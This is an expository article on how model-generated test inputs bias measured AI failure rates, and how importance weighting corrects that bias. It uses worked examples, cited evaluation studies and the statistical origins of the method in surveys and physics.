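# Biased generated test distributions in AI evaluation and correcting them by reweighting

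## What a failure rate measures and why the test inputs matter

Developers test an AI system by giving it a set of inputs and counting the failures, such as dangerous advice, a wrong sum or a recommendation of software that doesn't exist. The share of responses that fail is the measured failure rate. Some inputs come from people and some from logs of real use, but often another language model writes them, since it can produce as many as the developer wants on any theme. A generated set rarely has the same mix of requests as real use. Because almost every system fails more on some kinds of request than on others, the failure rate on the generated set can differ greatly from the rate in real use, in bad cases by a factor of ten or a hundred. Statisticians have methods for correcting this difference, chiefly by giving each test case a weight. How well those methods work depends on what the failure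 rate is meant to measure.

### An average over inputs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same system can respond differently each time it receives the same input x, such as a particular message to an assistant. A *judge* (a fixed rule, a person or another model) labels each response as a failure or not, and f(x) is the chance that the judge marks a failure on input x. For example, f(x) might be near zero for a friendly greeting and one half for a skilful attempt at manipulation.

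The *target distribution*, P, gives each input the probability with which it turns up in the situation that the evaluator cares about, usually real use. The *failure rate* p is the average of f(x) over P:

p = Σ P(x) f(x), summed over all possible inputs x.

The definition also applies outside language models. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used it for a simulated racing car, where x was the shape of the track, and a simulated humanoid, where x was the starting posture.

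Only f is a property of the system. Changing P changes p even when the system stays the same, so "this model fails 2% of the time" is incomplete without the distribution. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results for one model under two distributions. On conversations that OpenAI had picked for being hard for its existing models, GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy 17.8% of the time. For ordinary traffic, OpenAI took recent de-identified conversations, had GPT-5.5 generate a new final reply, and estimated that an automatic labeller would flag about 0.056% of turns under the harassment policy. The first rate is a little over 300 times the second. Some of that gap may come from differences in labelling, and OpenAI warns that its traffic estimates sometimes have significant biases, but the choice of conversations probably accounts for most of it.

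Evaluators can also easily mistake the direction of the gap. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models invent the names of software packages. All five did so more often on prompts written by a language model than on curated questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other for help. The paper concludes that the Stack Overflow rates are lower bounds on the rates in deployment. The comparison doesn't establish this, because it doesn't include prompts from working developers, which could be easier than both test sets.

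The evaluator also chooses P, and it need not represent real use. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took school arithmetic problems with blanks for the names and numbers, and defined P as the uniform distribution over roughly 100,000 ways of filling in each template. Real users don't send that mixture of problems, but the failure rate is still well defined. If P does represent real use, the evaluator must specify which use is included. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured failures in ChatGPT traffic but excluded enterprise accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so their production rates apply only to the remaining traffic.

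### An assistant with three types of request

Suppose an assistant receives ordinary, ambiguous and manipulative requests, and its failure rate is constant within each type. A developer uses a language model as the *generator*, Q, which is the model or procedure that produces the test cases actually used. The language model writes many more manipulative requests than real users send.

| Type of request | Share in real use (P) | Share from the generator (Q) | Failure rate within the type |
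|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 30% | 0.1% |
| Ambiguous | 9% | 30% | 1% |
| Manipulative | 1% | 40% | 20% |

In real use the three types contribute 0.09%, 0.09% and 0.20%, so the true failure rate is 0.38%. More than half of all failures come from the third type, which makes up one request in a hundred. With the generator's inputs, the contributions are 0.03%, 0.30% and 8.00%, which add up to 8.33%, about 22 times the true rate. The assistant is the same in both calculations, and the judge may have labelled every response correctly.

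The error carries over into plans based on the measured rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the expected number of requests to forecast incidents, and presents this as "direct estimation of operational risk under realistic deployment conditions". This calculation is sound if the test inputs and the expected requests come from the same distribution. For a million real requests to the assistant in the example, the true rate gives a forecast of 3,800 failures, while the rate measured on generated inputs gives 83,300.

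For simplicity, the example assumes that a manipulative request from the generator is exactly as hard for the assistant as one from a real user. Generators can also produce requests that are easier or harder than real ones.

### How far chance moves the figure

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw n inputs independently from P, run the system once on each, and divide the number of failures by n. Statisticians call this plain Monte Carlo. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the rate it aims at, is

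sqrt(p(1 − p)/n).

The same formula holds for draws from Q, with the rate under Q in place of p. A developer who runs 1,000 generated tests and gets a failure rate of 8.33% can therefore report a standard error of 0.87 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 6.6% to 10.0%. The arithmetic is correct, but the interval is for the failure rate under Q, and the true rate of 0.38% lies far outside it. Running a million tests would shrink the standard error to 0.03 points but leave the estimate around 8.33%.

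Chance enters such a figure at two points, since it decides which input arrives and also which output the system happens to sample. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, notes that one model evaluated twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources. He treats the questions in a test as draws from a large unseen population of questions, and splits the variance of a score (the average squared distance from its mean) into a part for the choice of question and a part for the randomness of the answer. With pass-or-fail labels the split is

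Var(label) = Var(f(X)) + E[f(X)(1 − f(X))],

where X is an input drawn at random and E means the average over such draws. The distinction matters for anyone deciding how to spend a budget of test runs. Asking each question K times and averaging the answers divides the part for the answer by K and does nothing to the part for the question. In an illustration of Miller's, where questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, a second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of further answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

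If all requests of a type are equally risky, about nine tenths of the variance for the assistant under real use comes from sampling its answers. Sampling ten answers to each of 1,000 real requests would reduce the standard error from 0.19 percentage points to about 0.09, while using the same 10,000 runs on 10,000 different requests would reduce it to 0.06. If instead one in five manipulative requests always caused a failure and the rest never did, and the other types were split likewise in their own proportions, the failure rate would still be 0.38%, but repeated answers would not reduce the standard error.

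Real systems seem somewhat closer to this second picture, at least in arithmetic. Kim and colleagues found that about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on one template involved a single value, the fraction 2/7. Asked for two sevenths of 84 golf balls, the model answered 12. (They counted a failure only when a majority vote over several answers was wrong, which filters out many accidental slips and so makes the concentration look stronger.) A large number of responses can therefore rest on a small sample of inputs. The incident forecasts in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* use 9,000 responses per model, but only 90 prompts. They estimate a model's behavior on those 90 prompts much more precisely than its behavior on prompts in general.

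The formula for the standard error also assumes independent inputs. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that ignoring the grouping made the standard error about three times too small. The same problem would arise with a thousand prompts that a generator produced from fifty starting ideas.

When a test finds no failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the true failure rate may not be zero. Evaluators usually use the rule of three instead. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n independent tests without a failure, the evaluator can put the rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the same arithmetic in reverse in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They calculate that in 100,000 samples, a failure with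 a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. When the inputs are generated, the bound applies only to the failure rate under Q. If the generator never produces the kind of request that causes failures, even a million clean tests put no limit on how often the model fails on those requests in use.

### Why evaluators don't simply sample real use

The obvious remedy is to draw the test inputs from P, but hardly anyone outside the companies that run the systems can do so. Real conversations are private, and as Sheahan and Carroll point out, developers usually cannot share them with safety organisations or academics. Even a developer has no such conversations before launching an entirely new kind of product.

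Evaluators who do have the data still need a lot of it, because failures are rare. For small failure rates, the relative error of plain Monte Carlo is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures observed, so an error of 10% takes about a hundred failures, or some 26,000 real requests in the example. Kim and colleagues calculate that the same precision takes ten million runs when the failure rate is one in 100,000. Uesato and colleagues describe a hypothetical car maker for whom one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to drive at least that far to be reasonably confident that its car is good enough, and under the rule of three it would need 300 million miles without a crash. The humanoid in their own experiments fell about once in 110,000 episodes after 300,000 episodes of training, so testing it by plain Monte Carlo could easily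 take more episodes than training it did.

Most of those runs use inputs that were unlikely to cause a failure. In the sample that Sheahan and Carroll drew from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, 3% of the entries consisted of a single message that only greeted the model. For the assistant in the example, a thousand requests from real use would include about ten manipulative requests and lead to about four failures, while a thousand from the generator would include 400 manipulative requests and lead to about 83 failures. The generated set is clearly more useful to a developer who wants to see how the assistant fails and fix it.

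Evaluators therefore often test on a "deliberately distorted slice" of possible inputs, as Williams and colleagues call it. Williams and colleagues don't object to this as a stress test, but the resulting failure rate is misleading when read as a forecast of how often the model will fail in use.

### Generator bias and the errors that resemble it

An estimator is a rule for computing a number from test results. Its *bias* is the average result it would give over many repetitions of the whole test, minus the quantity it is supposed to estimate. Its *variance* is the average squared distance between its results and their average, and its *standard error* is the square root of the variance. The *mean squared error*, a common measure of total inaccuracy, equals the bias squared plus the variance.

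With 1,000 generated tests, the raw failure rate in the example has a bias of 7.95 points and a standard error of 0.87, for a total error of about 8.0 points. Plain sampling of 1,000 real requests has no bias and an error of 0.19 points. Even one real request, scored as 0% or 100%, gives an estimate with a smaller typical error (6.2 points) than 1,000 generated ones. The comparison shows how inaccurate the raw rate is, though it doesn't justify running only one test.

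Generator bias is the part of the error that comes from using Q instead of P. It is separate from sampling noise, which more independent tests reduce, and from judge error, which no choice of inputs removes. The failure rate defined above is the rate at which the judge marks failures, so if the judge labels poorly, the result is an accurate average of wrong labels. For example, GPT-5.5 scored lower than its predecessor on hateful content. OpenAI traced this to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations.

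Small errors of this kind distort the measured rate most when true failures are rare. If the judge in the example wrongly flagged one in 200 harmless responses, the measured rate in real use would more than double, from 0.38% to 0.88%, while the rate on generated inputs would rise only from 8.33% to 8.79%.

People sometimes disagree about what should count as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 6.10% of one model's responses were gibberish, while another model failed to refuse 14.14% of the time but was almost never incoherent. The gap between the two models' failure rates depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advises against comparing its scores with those in earlier cards because the policies, graders and datasets have changed.

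Training a system on the test inputs, or on similar ones, also distorts the measured failure rate. It lowers f(x) on those inputs but may leave it unchanged on others, so the measured rate is too low even if the test set had the right mixture of types when the developer drew it. To check for this in its tests of resistance to adversarial prompts, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that had contributed nothing to Astra's training data. A system that had only learned the habits of the attacker used in training would do worse on that half.

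## How generated inputs change the measured failure rate

The generator in the example produces far more manipulative requests than real users do, and whether anyone can correct for the difference depends on how it arose. If the developer chose the generator's shares of the three types deliberately and knows their shares in real use, the developer can calculate the factor by which the test over-represents each type and correct the average for it. Such a generator is a *proposal*, which the evaluator deliberately skews towards failures and for which the evaluator can compute the probability of each input. If the developer instead asked a language model for a realistic set of requests and got the same 30%, 30% and 40%, the generator is a *surrogate generator*. The developer wants it to imitate the target distribution, but nobody knows how much it differs from that distribution.

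A language model told to "write realistic user requests" is a surrogate rather than a proposal, even when the evaluator has full access to the model. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token it could choose, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a request x gives the exact value of Q(x). But the correction also needs P(x), and there is no formula for the probability that a real user types a particular sentence. In practice Q(x) often can't be calculated either, because developers add topic lists, filters and a step that removes near-duplicates, all of which change the chance that a request ends up in the test.

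Instructing a model to "write realistic requests that are likely to trip up an assistant" deliberately skews the inputs, as sampling from a proposal distribution does, but by an amount that nobody can compute.

### Which departures from real inputs matter

The error that the generator causes is

(rate under Q) − (rate under P) = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] f(x).

Since Q and P each add up to one, the sum would be zero if the system failed equally often on every input, however unrealistic the generated inputs were. Differences between generated and real inputs bias the measured rate only if they are correlated with failure. A generator that always uses American spelling is unrealistic, but this probably doesn't matter for most systems, whereas generating slightly too many manipulative requests can make the estimate badly wrong.

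Grouping the inputs by type splits the error in two. Let P_k and Q_k be the shares of type k in real use and in the test, and let r_k and s_k be the system's failure rates on real and on generated inputs of that type. Then

error = Σ (Q_k − P_k) r_k + Σ Q_k (s_k − r_k).

The first sum is the error from a wrong mix of topics, and the second is the error from a wrong level of difficulty within each topic. In the example, the first is 7.95 points and the second is zero. If the generator's manipulative requests were cruder than real ones and worked 5% of the time instead of 20%, the second sum would be −6 points. The measured rate would fall from 8.33% to 2.33%, which is closer to the true rate because the two errors partly cancel. If the crude requests worked once in 800 attempts, the errors would cancel exactly, but only until a change to the assistant altered its failure rates.

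Model-written test questions often seem to be too easy. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of DROP and of CondaQA, a reading test about negation. After much work on the prompts, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions met the guidelines. GPT-4 Turbo also edited passages and questions to test whether a small change leads models to adjust their answers correctly, and researchers in the field generally preferred its edits to those by people. Yet the tested models performed better on the generated material than on the human-written material. Checking the quality of each item wouldn't have revealed this, because an easy question can satisfy every guideline.

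Generated inputs can also make the measured failure rate too high. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) presents CHASE, a method for making a model write problems that it can't easily solve itself. All 15 models it tested found these problems hard, while simpler prompting methods produced easier problems with many errors. Model-written prompts can also be harder than human ones, as with the invented software packages. The direction of the error therefore depends on the task and on what the developer asked for.

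Low diversity has a more predictable effect on the measured failure rate. Developers usually request prompts in batches. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) explains that these batches repeat each other because the model does not retain earlier ones and returns to the same high-probability ideas. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random, varies the wording more than the ideas. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) attributes the problem partly to training on human ratings, since raters favour familiar text. It also reports that generated data remained less diverse than real data even when the prompts specified attributes for each item. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), synthetic conversations formed their own cluster, which contained several dense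 clumps. Neither a real dataset nor a version of it that a model had rewritten to remove toxic content had these clumps, which suggests that they arise when a model writes without a real text to start from.

Suppose a generator had learned the true shares of the three types perfectly, but produced each type in proportion to the square of its share. The shares would become about 99.0%, 1.0% and 0.01%, and the measured failure rate would be 0.11%, less than a third of the true rate. Concentrating on typical inputs lowers the rate whenever failures are more common on unusual ones. (It raises the rate if the system happens to fail on one of the repeated ideas.)

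In the extreme case, one type of input is missing. For example, a model with safety training might refuse to write manipulative requests. If the other two types kept their real proportions, the measured failure rate would be 0.18%, less than half the true rate.

### Simulated users

When an agent talks with a customer over many turns, the test input is everything the customer does in the conversation, and evaluators usually have a language model play the customer. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the simulated user receives private instructions, such as to return an air purifier. The agent uses software tools to look up and change orders, and a program checks the final state of the database. Researchers can replace the simulated user with a person while keeping the agent and tasks the same, so τ-bench allows an unusually direct comparison between generated inputs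 and real ones, although the people in such studies are also acting out a role.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran the retail tasks five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and user. They then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, and gave these 18 tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants, about five points below the simulated average, which was 50% by design. The gaps at individual levels were much larger. The calibration error, which is the absolute difference between simulated and human success at each level, averaged in proportion to the number of human attempts, was 15.1 points for US participants. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks where it always failed with the simulated user, and with only 39.0% on the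 tasks with 60% simulated success.

The first of those gaps is partly due to how the tasks were chosen. A task that the agent completes 30% of the time has a one in six chance of failing in all five runs, so some of the "0%" tasks would probably have gone better in a sixth run with the same simulator. The gap on the moderate tasks is harder to explain this way. The agent succeeded 67.8% of the time over all 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the user, so fresh runs of the "60%" tasks should have come out slightly above 60%, if anything. But there were only three such tasks.

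*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. With people, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time, a failure rate of 36.4%. With most of the general-purpose simulators it succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time, a failure rate of 22.2%. The paper also combined measures of conversational behavior, task outcomes and survey ratings into an index of likeness to human users. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

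The simulated users' calibration errors are weaker evidence against them. The formula uses absolute differences, so chance alone produces a positive value, and one group of people measured against another had an error of 8.1 points. GPT-4o as the simulated user had an error of 9.6 points, so it reproduced the agent's success rates at different levels of difficulty almost as well as a second group of people did. It still sounded very different from people. Only 1% of its turns were three words or shorter, compared with 29% for people, and 49% contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3%.

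Zhou and colleagues argue that simulators make the test easier because they cooperate, supply all the details at the start and rarely get annoyed. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that early details make it easier. It used GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and had seven models play the user, with written instructions that included waiting for the agent to ask before giving information. Breaking this rule was the most common fault, but the agent's success rate was on average 4.3 points lower in conversations where it happened, and the direction of the effect varied. The comparison wasn't controlled, since early disclosure wasn't randomly assigned, and a weaker agent might benefit more from early details. Disclosure did change what the test measured, because the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful conversations where the user had volunteered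 information, and so received the same credit for less work.

The agent's success rate was 51.5 points lower when the simulated user gave up early or accepted an outcome that its instructions ruled out. Incompetent simulators can thus raise the measured failure rate, while cooperative ones lower it. This may explain why average success with the same agent ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across the seven simulator models that Jain and Sandhu tested. The effect of incompetence also fits a puzzling result from Zhou and colleagues, in which four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation gave lower success rates than human users did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following, not to realism.

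Prompting a model for more realism doesn't reliably make its output more realistic. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back after errors. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% in people's turns on those tasks. But the share of uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points. A developer who adjusts the prompt until the requests look right corrects only the features that someone thought to check.

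The size of the error also depends on whom the simulator represents. Seshadri and colleagues found a success rate of 50.6% and a calibration error of 11.7 points for US speakers of Standard American English, compared with 39.4% and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. They also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and judged the agent alone to be at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but only 24.5% of the human ones. A simulator with the right overall failure rate could therefore still lead developers to work on the wrong problem.

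### Machine-like style and kinship

Generated text also differs from human text in ways unrelated to topic or difficulty, and these differences directly affect the results of some tests. A membership-inference attack is a method for inferring whether a text was in a model's training data, typically by checking whether the text is unusually predictable to the model. To evaluate an attack, researchers need texts that were certainly not in the training data, and some have used machine-written ones. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, tested how this substitution affects attacks on GPT-Neo, a small open model. They measured success as the probability that an attack scores a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The result was 0.66 with human-written outside texts, but fell to 0.20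 when Llama 3.1 wrote the outside texts by continuing the first 30 tokens of the human ones.

The attack now rated the machine-written texts as more likely training material than the real training texts. Language models assign high probability to text that language models write, and the attack couldn't distinguish this from memorization. One of the five attacks, which adjusts for how well a text compresses, stayed above 0.5, and the paper describes it as more robust. But it reached 0.996 in one comparison, when no attack had exceeded 0.79 on human text. This jump suggests that it was also detecting machine writing, which inflated its score.

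Familiar phrasing probably makes generated inputs easier to handle and an ordinary failure rate too low. A system might also behave differently because it recognises a test. The advantage could be greatest for the model that wrote the inputs or for closely related models. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) tested search systems for this advantage on 51 real queries, plus 18 written by GPT-4 and 13 by an older model, T5. The generated queries were longer, and search systems generally scored higher on them. In a regression on a score between 0 and 1, a query by GPT-4 was associated with an increase of 0.059 under human judges, and replacing the human judges with GPT-4 was associated with an increase of 0.207. GPT-based systems seemed to benefit most from GPT-4's queries and labels. However, the evidence for favouritism by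 GPT-4 as a judge is weak, because the effect was small on both scoring measures and statistically significant on only one.

Self-bias, the advantage that a model has on a test it wrote, shows up more clearly in translation. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in four languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated all the texts into English, and the model that had written a test also graded it. Each model came first on its own test, with an average rank between 1.1 and 1.2 out of three, compared with about 1.5 to 1.8 on the other two models' tests. Some of the advantage remained when an independent program did the grading, and this part must come from the inputs. It ranged from about a sixth of the original advantage for Claude to four fifths for GPT-4.1.

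The paper attributes the self-bias to low diversity in the generated texts. A model writing in a language it knows poorly reuses a few patterns, which it then translates better than its competitors do. About 22% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition. Keeping the 50 most varied texts out of 200, instead of the 50 most repetitive, reduced the self-bias by about a third for Gemini and GPT-4.1 and eliminated it for Claude. With chat prompts in English and Korean, which all three models write fluently, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias, though GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about a fifth of a place too high. Most evaluations of assistants use English, so self-bias is probably a smaller problem for them than the translation results suggest.

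In *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven models wrote questions and answer keys in mathematics and language understanding. Compared with human-made tests, a model's own test overstated its accuracy by about 10% of the average model's accuracy in mathematics and 6% in language understanding. When three possible causes were measured separately in mathematics, wrong answer keys added about 9%, the choice of questions 2.5% and the style 2%. These parts overlap, so they don't add up to the total. Most of this self-bias is therefore judge error, which arises because a model that gets a question wrong when writing the key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test, and the key then marks it as correct.

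### When the ranking of systems survives

Many evaluators only want to know which of two systems fails less often. If a generator raises both failure rates by the same amount, the comparison is unharmed. In general, for systems A and B,

measured gap = true gap + (bias for A − bias for B).

The order of A and B can change only if the biases in their measured failure rates differ by more than the true gap between those rates. If A fails less often than B on every type of input, it also does so under every mix of those types, so a wrong mix can't reverse the order.

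The ranking of two systems can reverse when each does better than the other on some inputs. Let A be the assistant from the example, and let B be a version of A with extra training against manipulation, which made it worse at ordinary requests.

| Type of request | Failure rate of A | Failure rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Ambiguous | 1% | 1% |
| Manipulative | 20% | 5% |
| All, in real use | 0.38% | 0.59% |
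| All, on generated inputs | 8.33% | 2.45% |

In real use, B fails about one and a half times as often as A. On the generated inputs, A fails more than three times as often as B, so a developer who relied on them would release the wrong system. A less distorted generator can also reverse the ranking. B's failure rate is 0.4 points higher than A's on ordinary requests and 15 points lower on manipulative ones, so B has the lower measured failure rate whenever the test contains more than one manipulative request for every 37.5 ordinary ones. If ambiguous requests stay at 9%, B overtakes A when manipulative requests make up about 2.4% of the test instead of 1%.

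Kinship between a system and the model that generated the test can reverse a ranking even if the mix of topics is perfect, because it lowers only that system's failure rate. Xu and colleagues studied three models of similar quality, and each ranked first on the test it wrote. When the same models wrote and graded tests for three weaker open models, they all ranked Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 third. Rahmani and colleagues found moderate to high agreement between the rankings of search systems on real and synthetic tests, even though the synthetic scores were too high. But a large gap in quality does not guarantee the right ranking if the systems are strong on different inputs. Gill and colleagues found that their generated reading tests ranked models differently from the human-written originals.

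Using several generators helps with errors specific to one of them. Yuan and colleagues had their seven models pool their topics, paraphrase each other's questions and check each other's answers, and then gave more weight to the tests that agreed best with the pool. The average correlation with results on human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. But weighting by agreement can't remove errors that all the generators share, which likely include a bias toward typical requests.

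## Importance weights

An evaluator who can compute how likely each test case is under both the generator and real use can remove the generator's bias without running any new tests. The evaluator multiplies each failure by its *importance weight*,

w(x) = P(x)/Q(x),

and divides the total by the number of tests. A request that is three times as common in real use as in the test has a weight of 3, so a failure on it counts as three failures.

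For 1,000 requests from the generator in the example, the expected numbers are:

| Type of request | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90%/30% = 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Ambiguous | 9%/30% = 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Manipulative | 1%/40% = 0.025 | 80 | 2.0 |
| All | | 83.3 | 3.8 |

The weighted failures total 3.8 in 1,000, so the true failure rate is 0.38%. The 80 failures on manipulative requests count as only 2 because such requests are 40 times as common in the test as in real use.

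Each of these weights applies to a whole type of request, which is enough here only because the example assumes that generated requests are as hard as real ones of the same type. Weights for individual requests would also correct a difference in difficulty. For example, if the generator wrote too many crude attempts at manipulation, a crude attempt would get a lower weight than a skilful one.

### Why the weighted average is unbiased

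The method rests on an identity that takes four lines:

E_P[f] = Σ P(x) f(x), over all inputs x

= Σ P(x) f(x), over the inputs with Q(x) > 0

= Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · f(x), over the same inputs

= E_Q[f P/Q].

The top line defines the failure rate. The next line leaves out the inputs that the generator never produces, which doesn't change the value as long as P(x) f(x) is zero for all of them. This condition, called *coverage*, requires Q to give positive probability to every failure that P can produce. Q(x) is positive for the remaining inputs, so we can multiply and divide by it, and the result is an average over Q.

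In practice the evaluator has n test inputs x_1, ..., x_n and a label y_i for each, which is 1 if the judge marks a failure and 0 otherwise. The weighted failure rate is

(1/n) Σ w(x_i) y_i.

For a given input x, the label is 1 with probability f(x), so w(x)y has expected value w(x)f(x). Averaging that over inputs drawn from Q gives E_Q[f P/Q], which equals p by the identity. Each term in the sum therefore has expected value p, and so does the mean of the terms. Owen's lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (2018) give the same proof with integrals in place of sums.

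The proof holds for any number of tests, even one. A single test of the assistant in the example can give a weighted failure rate of 0%, 2.5%, 30% or 300%. None of these is close to 0.38%, but their average over many repetitions approaches it. The likely error of any one estimate depends on the spread of the weights.

Kahn and Mann (1957) explained the idea with dice in *Monte Carlo*, a draft book chapter. Two fair dice total three with probability 1/18. If both dice are loaded so that a one and a two each come up a third of the time, a total of three is four times as common, and weighting each such throw by 1/4 gives the right answer. If the dice instead show only ones and twos, each half the time, they total three half the time, and a weight of 1/9 brings the estimate back to 1/18. The coverage condition still holds even though these dice never show a number above two, because no throw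 with a higher number can total three.

### Origins in surveys and physics

Survey statisticians came to this kind of weighting because the units they sample differ in size. Rao (1961), in *Sampling procedures involving unequal probability selection*, gives the example of corn production, which depends heavily on a farm's acreage, so a survey is more precise if it picks large farms more often. He credits Hansen and Hurwitz with first considering unequal probabilities for this purpose, in 1943. When the survey can pick the same farm twice, the statistician estimates the total by dividing each sampled farm's output by the probability of picking it in a single draw, then averaging the results.

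Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, extended the theory to surveys that pick each farm at most once. Their estimator divides a farm's output by the probability that the farm ends up anywhere in the sample, so a farm with a one in ten chance of inclusion stands for ten farms. The weight depends only on the selection probability because every farm counts once in a survey total. An evaluator also needs P(x) in the numerator because some requests are more common than others.

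Physicists wanted to know how often nuclear particles get through a shield. In a faithful simulation almost none do, so they simulated too many of the events that help a particle get through, such as collisions that send it forward or take little of its energy, and corrected the count with a weight. Kahn and Marshall (1953), in *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*, presented this method, importance sampling, as one of three general ideas for getting the same accuracy from fewer simulated cases. Kahn and Mann warn that a simulation designed to measure penetration is very poor at measuring how many particles bounce back. Likewise, a test set skewed towards one kind of failure may give a poor estimate of another, even though the weights are correct for both.

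### When the generator misses some failures

The proof requires coverage, exact values of P and Q, and correct labels from the judge. The usual standard error also requires independent draws. Missing coverage is the most dangerous gap because the test results may barely show it.

Take again the generator that refuses to write manipulative requests, and suppose that it writes ordinary and ambiguous requests instead, half each. Their weights are 90%/50% = 1.8 and 9%/50% = 0.18, and the weighted failure rate is

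0.5 × 1.8 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 0.18 × 1% = 0.18%.

The weights correct the proportions of the two remaining types, but the estimate still misses more than half of all failures.

Evaluators usually check weights by taking their average. If Q covers everything that P can produce, the average should be close to 1, because Σ Q(x) · P(x)/Q(x) equals the sum of P(x), which is 1. If part of P is missing, the average falls to the share of real use that the generator covers, which is 0.99 here. With 1,000 tests, the average has a standard error of about 0.026, so a shortfall of 0.01 could easily be chance. The developer would need some 26,000 tests before the shortfall reached two standard errors. Even then, the developer would learn from the weights only that the test leaves out about 1% of real requests, not how often the assistant fails on them.

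With three types, anyone can see that one is missing. With free-form text nobody has a complete list of types to compare against.

A generator can also meet the coverage condition and still miss failures. Owen gives an example in which the goal is to estimate how often at least one of two independent standard normal random numbers exceeds 6. He used an adaptive sampler, which repeatedly draws a batch and moves the centre of its distribution towards the draws closest to the target region. After ten batches of 1,000, it had moved towards large values of only one number, and its estimate was about half the true value. Coverage still held, because a normal distribution gives every region some probability, but draws in which the other number exceeded 6 had become so unlikely that none could be expected in the sample.

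Wu and Hilton (2024) note the same limit for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimate how often a small model produces a particular next token on inputs drawn from a precisely specified distribution. If inputs that lead to this token are hard to find, importance sampling will probably return an estimate of zero.

### Wrong probabilities, dependent draws and judge errors

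Weights computed from the wrong Q bias the result even with full coverage. Suppose the developer filters out half of the original generator's manipulative requests but keeps the old weights. The test now contains 37.5% ordinary, 37.5% ambiguous and 25% manipulative requests. The weighted failure rate is 0.35%, and the average weight rises to 1.24. This is a large warning for a mistake that changes the result by less than a tenth. The missing type cut the result by more than half but produced almost no warning. The two differ because the average weight depends mainly on common requests with large weights, while the error in the failure rate depends on which types of request the failures occur on.

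Checking that the weights average 1 can't detect a mistake in P if the assumed shares add up to one. A developer who mistakenly believes that manipulative requests make up 2% of real use and ordinary ones 89% gets a weighted rate of 0.58%, and the average weight is still exactly 1. This limitation matters most when the evaluator has to estimate P from limited data.

Dependence between draws is a less serious problem. The weighted rate stays unbiased as long as each input, taken alone, comes from Q, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are dependent. But the usual formula for the standard error assumes independence. If a thousand prompts come from fifty starting ideas, and the twenty versions of each idea have the same weight and always pass or fail together, the true standard error is about 4.5 times what the formula gives.

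Dependence does cause bias when the results influence how the evaluator combines them. An evaluator who tests in several rounds might weight each round by its precision, normally the inverse of its variance. Owen warns against using estimated variances for this, because they typically correlate with the estimates. In the worst case, a round with no failures has an estimated failure rate and variance of zero, so it would receive all the weight.

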